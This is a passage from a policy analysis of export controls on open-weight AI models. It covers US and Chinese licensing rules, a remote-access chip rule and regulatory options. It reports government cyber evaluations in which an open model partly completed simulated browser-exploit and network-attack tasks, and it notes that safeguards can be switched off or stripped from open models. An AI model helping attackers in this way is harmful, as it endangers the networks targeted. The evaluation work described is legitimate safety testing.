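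| Customers abroad use an API | No export of the model under BIS's old opinions, but Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 (unsettled) | Outside the controls (clear) |
| Vetted users abroad download the weights | Normally no licence needed (clear); whether the weights count as published depends on the vetting (unsettled) | Export, with either an automatic or an ordinary licence (unsettled) |
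| Anyone can download the weights | Outside the EAR once public (clear), and during the upload (probable) | Export, with an automatic licence (clear) |
| A company in São Paulo fine-tunes the public weights and sells the result | Outside the EAR (probable) | Outside the controls (probable) |

The buyer's own government may restrict the minority stake even if the developer's does not. An American fund could not buy a private stake in the Chinese developer, because the model's training compute is thirty times the 10^25-operation threshold in the US outbound rule. On the Chinese side, the National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions about MOFCOM's registration duty.

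A Chinese developer can't avoid the licence for the Munich deal by keeping ownership of the intellectual property. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that giving a foreign customer the right to use the technology can count as an export even if ownership doesn't change. For an American developer, the main risk in the same deal is an is-informed letter from BIS.

Vetting users before sharing weights is more cautious than publishing them, but it can leave the developer with more legal duties. In the United States, weights count as unpublished if the vetting is restrictive, so the developer has to check each recipient. In China, the promised automatic licence covers "open-sourcing", which may not include weights that most people cannot download.

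The São Paulo company has the most freedom. BIS has repealed its rule on weights trained abroad with American chips, and MOFCOM is concerned with technology leaving China, whereas the new weights start in Brazil. The company may have more trouble getting chips than getting the model. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since November 2026 to send advanced chips to Brazil and four other countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

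### How widely do people use open weights?

Chinese models, many of them open, accounted for about 61 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026, according to the National Law Review. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it probably overstates China's share of all AI use. Alibaba's Qwen family had been downloaded more than a billion times by then. That number is hard to interpret because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times, and a single download may serve millions of people.

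Qwen accounts for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, which is better evidence of lasting use because making a derivative takes work. Several governments' national AI projects also depend on foreign open weights. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think is built on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION project moved to a Qwen3 base. American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model.

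If China refused a licence for the next Qwen model, these projects could keep the models they already have but might not get the new one. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the same uncertainty for Indian businesses.

### How far behind are open models?

Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes two ways the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking abilities.

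The first test had 70 tasks, including reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, a lag of four months. In the second test, where models attacked simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, AISI put the gap at six to ten months.

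The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, makes similar comparisons. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, according to the National Law Review. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, an older American model. The two came out four months apart, not six, according to The Decoder's dates.

The newest estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry looks up when the best closed model had the score that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 now has on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. Open models therefore seem to be about six months behind closed ones in hacking. This is much weaker evidence about the gap in other dangerous subjects, such as biology.

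A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Moonshot's open model was about six months behind, but argues that each month now brings more progress than it used to. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

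One of their tests used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results, along with those from the 32-step attack on a simulated company network:

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
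| Browser flaws on which a model reached the most severe level of attack | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result may not carry over to a well-guarded one.

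The scores are also weak evidence of which model would help a real attacker more. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards might get more help from a weaker open model.

### Why do regulators act before release?

The developer of an open model can delete its download page, but other websites keep copies. People also make compressed, merged and fine-tuned versions whose weights differ from the original's, so a website can't find them all by comparing files. The developer could withdraw the licence, but a criminal would ignore that. The developer could also release an update that removes a dangerous ability, but nobody has to install it. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

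Governments therefore look for an earlier input to control that is harder to copy. Advanced chips are the obvious choice, and officials can restrict them without deciding whether model weights are speech.

BIS has used chip licences to restrict transfers of model weights. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The rule in the Federal Register requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Cloud companies also had to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips, according to the National Law Review. BIS was not enforcing its own control on weights at the time, so this condition covered transfers that it was not otherwise restricting. It is unclear how the promise would affect a cloud customer that wanted to publish its own model.

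### The data-centre control

The main example of acting early is section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS added on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to the National Law Review. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion, which can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips to China.

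A supplier needs a licence under the new section only if the data centre will provide Chinese and other restricted companies with computing power of more than 12 million in "total processing performance" (TPP). BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

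By a rough calculation, the limit still lets a Chinese developer with 750 rented H100s adapt an existing model, or train one of the size that led the open field in late 2024, but not train a new leading model from scratch. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 3 × 10^17. At that rate, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would take around four months. The invented model would take about 32 years, and finishing it in 100 days would need some 87,000 chips.

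Developers can't easily get around the limit by splitting the work between data centres. BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share workloads as a unified whole, and one large training run normally needs that kind of link. Renting through an intermediary counts too, according to the National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale notes that American operators are not exempt. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

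The main exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the system can't generate new content.

The rule might also affect developers of open models outside China. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is required when customers use remote access to train or supply models that they provide to Chinese companies. A company in Singapore that rents 50,000 chips to train an open model knows that people in China will download it. On a broad reading of the rule, the company is training a model that it will provide to them.

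A narrower reading is probably better, because the rule concerns computing power provided "to or for" particular companies, and a public release is not for any one company. But "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a careful data centre might still ask its customer about this. BIS could settle the point when it responds to comments on the rule.

Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, so BIS's authority over remote access is still in doubt. WilmerHale adds that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence but does not identify the prohibition the licence would lift.

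Even if the rule survives, it does not cover models that developers have already trained or computing power from Chinese-made chips. It is also a blunt way to deal with open releases, because a Chinese company that wants to publish a harmless translation model faces the same limit as one that plans to keep a hacking tool secret.

### Notice before release

Governments could also regulate the release itself. The lightest option is to require developers of very large models to notify officials before posting the weights. BIS could do this by amending section 734.7, as it did when it replaced the licence requirement for public encryption code with an email notification.

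Requiring notice carries little free-speech risk, since officials would have no application to refuse. The risk would grow if developers had to wait a month after giving notice. Advance notice would also be riskier than the encryption email, which developers could send as they posted. Officials who learned of a release a week early would have time to send an is-informed letter and try to stop it.

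The notice requirement would be fairly easy to enforce against companies that train at this scale, because there are few of them and they want to stay on good terms with the government. It would be much harder to enforce against the thousands of people who fine-tune public models, so BIS would do better to exempt them. The requirement would give users little reason to switch to foreign models, because American models would still be released.

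A notification rule would give defenders more time to prepare for new kinds of attack. AISI warns that the shrinking gap is reducing that time. Evaluators can work quickly, since AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results a week after Moonshot launched the model. They didn't need a notification rule in that case because Moonshot had offered access before it released the weights. Notice would help most when a developer planned to publish weights without offering access first.

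### Automatic licences

China's proposal goes further, because the developer needs a licence even though MOFCOM promises to grant it. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, usually with a wait of about ten working days, but has no procedure yet for technology. A similar wait would matter for an urgent security fix, but hardly for a release planned months ahead.

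Colville expects officials to monitor releases more than obstruct them. But the requirement could cover more than giant models. Four days after MOFCOM announced its draft, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that runs models more efficiently. The draft covers such "inference acceleration" for models in a global top ten, and one model that DeepInfer supports was the most used on OpenRouter. DeepInfer might therefore have needed a licence if the draft had been in force.

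MOFCOM says it will remove technology from the catalogue as it becomes outdated. It also promises extra help with some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. MOFCOM could offer that help for a private transfer to a member country, but an open release goes to every country at once.

An American version would be possible but hard to justify. BIS would have to keep the weights subject to the EAR, and a developer could argue that needing permission to publish is a prior restraint even if officials always give it. BIS could reduce that risk by setting a short deadline, after which the developer could publish without an answer. The system would then achieve little more than a notice requirement, and BIS would be more likely to lose in court. It would cause little substitution as long as officials granted the licences.

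### A capability test

BIS could add a third exception to the publication rule, alongside those for encryption and gun files, to cover the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Developers would then need a licence to post those weights, and officials could refuse it. BIS has the authority to write such a rule and could probably do so without first inviting public comments.

This proposal would carry the highest free-speech risk of any of these. The government could argue that nobody reads weights and that it objects only to what the model does. The Third Circuit largely accepted that reasoning for gun files. A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so others can study and check their work, which is close to the argument that persuaded the judges in *Bernstein*. The rule would have a better chance in court if it covered very few models and gave developers a quick decision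 and a right to appeal.

Officials would also have to choose the score at which a rule applies. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, so a rule would cover it if any success counted, but not if the model had to succeed most of the time. AISI thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open models, because evaluators did not tune the models for the tasks. A hostile buyer with spare chips could also train a model further after its release. A computation threshold would be easier to apply, but it would have the same problem with efficient models as the repealed threshold.

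The biggest problem is that foreign models can substitute for American ones. The best open models are Chinese, and BIS has no practical way to make a company in Beijing get a licence before it posts its own weights. If the rule stopped an American developer from publishing a model weaker than Kimi K3, people would download Kimi K3 instead. The rule makes much more sense for a model that is clearly ahead of every open model. BIS could limit the exception to such models and raise the threshold as open models improve, an idea from its repealed control.

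### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, for instance by giving the weights to testers first and to the public later. OpenAI did something similar with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, three months before OpenAI released it. Today's leading models are much more expensive to reproduce than GPT-2 was, so a delay should last longer now, but rivals can still catch up.

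Releasing a model to selected testers first also has the risk that one of them may leak the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online within about a week. Testing through an API avoids this, but testers then can't examine the weights or see how retraining changes the model.

Developers can choose to delay a release without raising a free-speech problem. A law requiring them to wait would be a prior restraint, though a short delay would be easier to defend than a ban. American export law currently gives developers a small reason not to wait, because weights shared with only a few testers are unpublished. BIS could fix this without much controversy by writing a licence exception for safety testing before a planned release.

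### A Wassenaar entry

Countries could reduce substitution by adopting the same control, most obviously through the Wassenaar Arrangement. However, the arrangement's general notes exempt material in the public domain. A new entry for model weights would therefore cover private transfers but not open releases, unless the members changed the notes or wrote an exception to them.

That would be difficult because the arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. The members took four years to fix their controls on intrusion software. The US rule implementing a new entry would also face the same First Amendment challenge as a rule BIS wrote alone.

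The larger difficulty is that China, which publishes the leading open models, is not a member, so the arrangement would not cover it. An agreement between the United States and China would cover far more. According to ChinaTalk, China's draft uses the same 10^26 threshold as the repealed American control and California's law on frontier models. MOFCOM says China wants talks with other countries about the risks of AI technology spreading or getting out of control. The two governments could start by agreeing to share test results before large releases, without either giving the other a veto.

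### Should governments restrict open releases?

In *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, argues that enforcing a ban on open models would be futile and that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can download a powerful one. He accepts that hackers can strip the safeguards from open models and that future ones may be dangerous. Writing in July, he judged that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage. The Kimi K3 test gives some reason to doubt that, at least for small companies with poor defences.

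His argument is strong against punishing people for having a file that is already widely available, but weaker against rules that apply before publication, when only one company has the file. Defenders could also prepare better if the rules required notice of what is coming.

Openness has benefits that a licensing system could damage. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on something that its developer can't change or shut down. The June order against Anthropic made the last benefit clearer. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them, according to the National Law Review.

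David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued after Kimi K3's launch that the United States should not slow itself down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mowshowitz objects to this use of Chinese models as an argument. He says people exaggerate how close the models are and then argue that American companies should drop their precautions. The measured US lead of about six months supports him, because it leaves room for a week or two of testing. It offers less support for a licensing process that might take half a year.

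The argument for regulation is that a mistake with an open release can't be undone, which is a reason to consider the targeted controls Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours. MOFCOM defends its proposed ban on exporting certain AI hacking tools by saying they could endanger everyone's security if non-state actors got them.

Supporters of open models can reply that the lag between closed and open models already protects people. If closed models reach a dangerous ability six months before open ones, defenders can use those months to find and fix flaws that attackers would later exploit with open models. This argument is good if defenders have access to the closed models and fix flaws quickly. It works better for software than for biology, where nobody can issue a patch.

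The reply also depends on open models staying behind closed ones. Notice and early testing are worthwhile even if they do, because they place little burden on developers. A power to refuse publication is much harder to justify while Chinese developers publish models as good as any it would block. It would be justified if an American company planned to post weights as capable as the best closed models and no comparable model was available to download. Foreign developers could not offer a substitute for several months, and a refusal would keep the weights from everyone else for at least that long.
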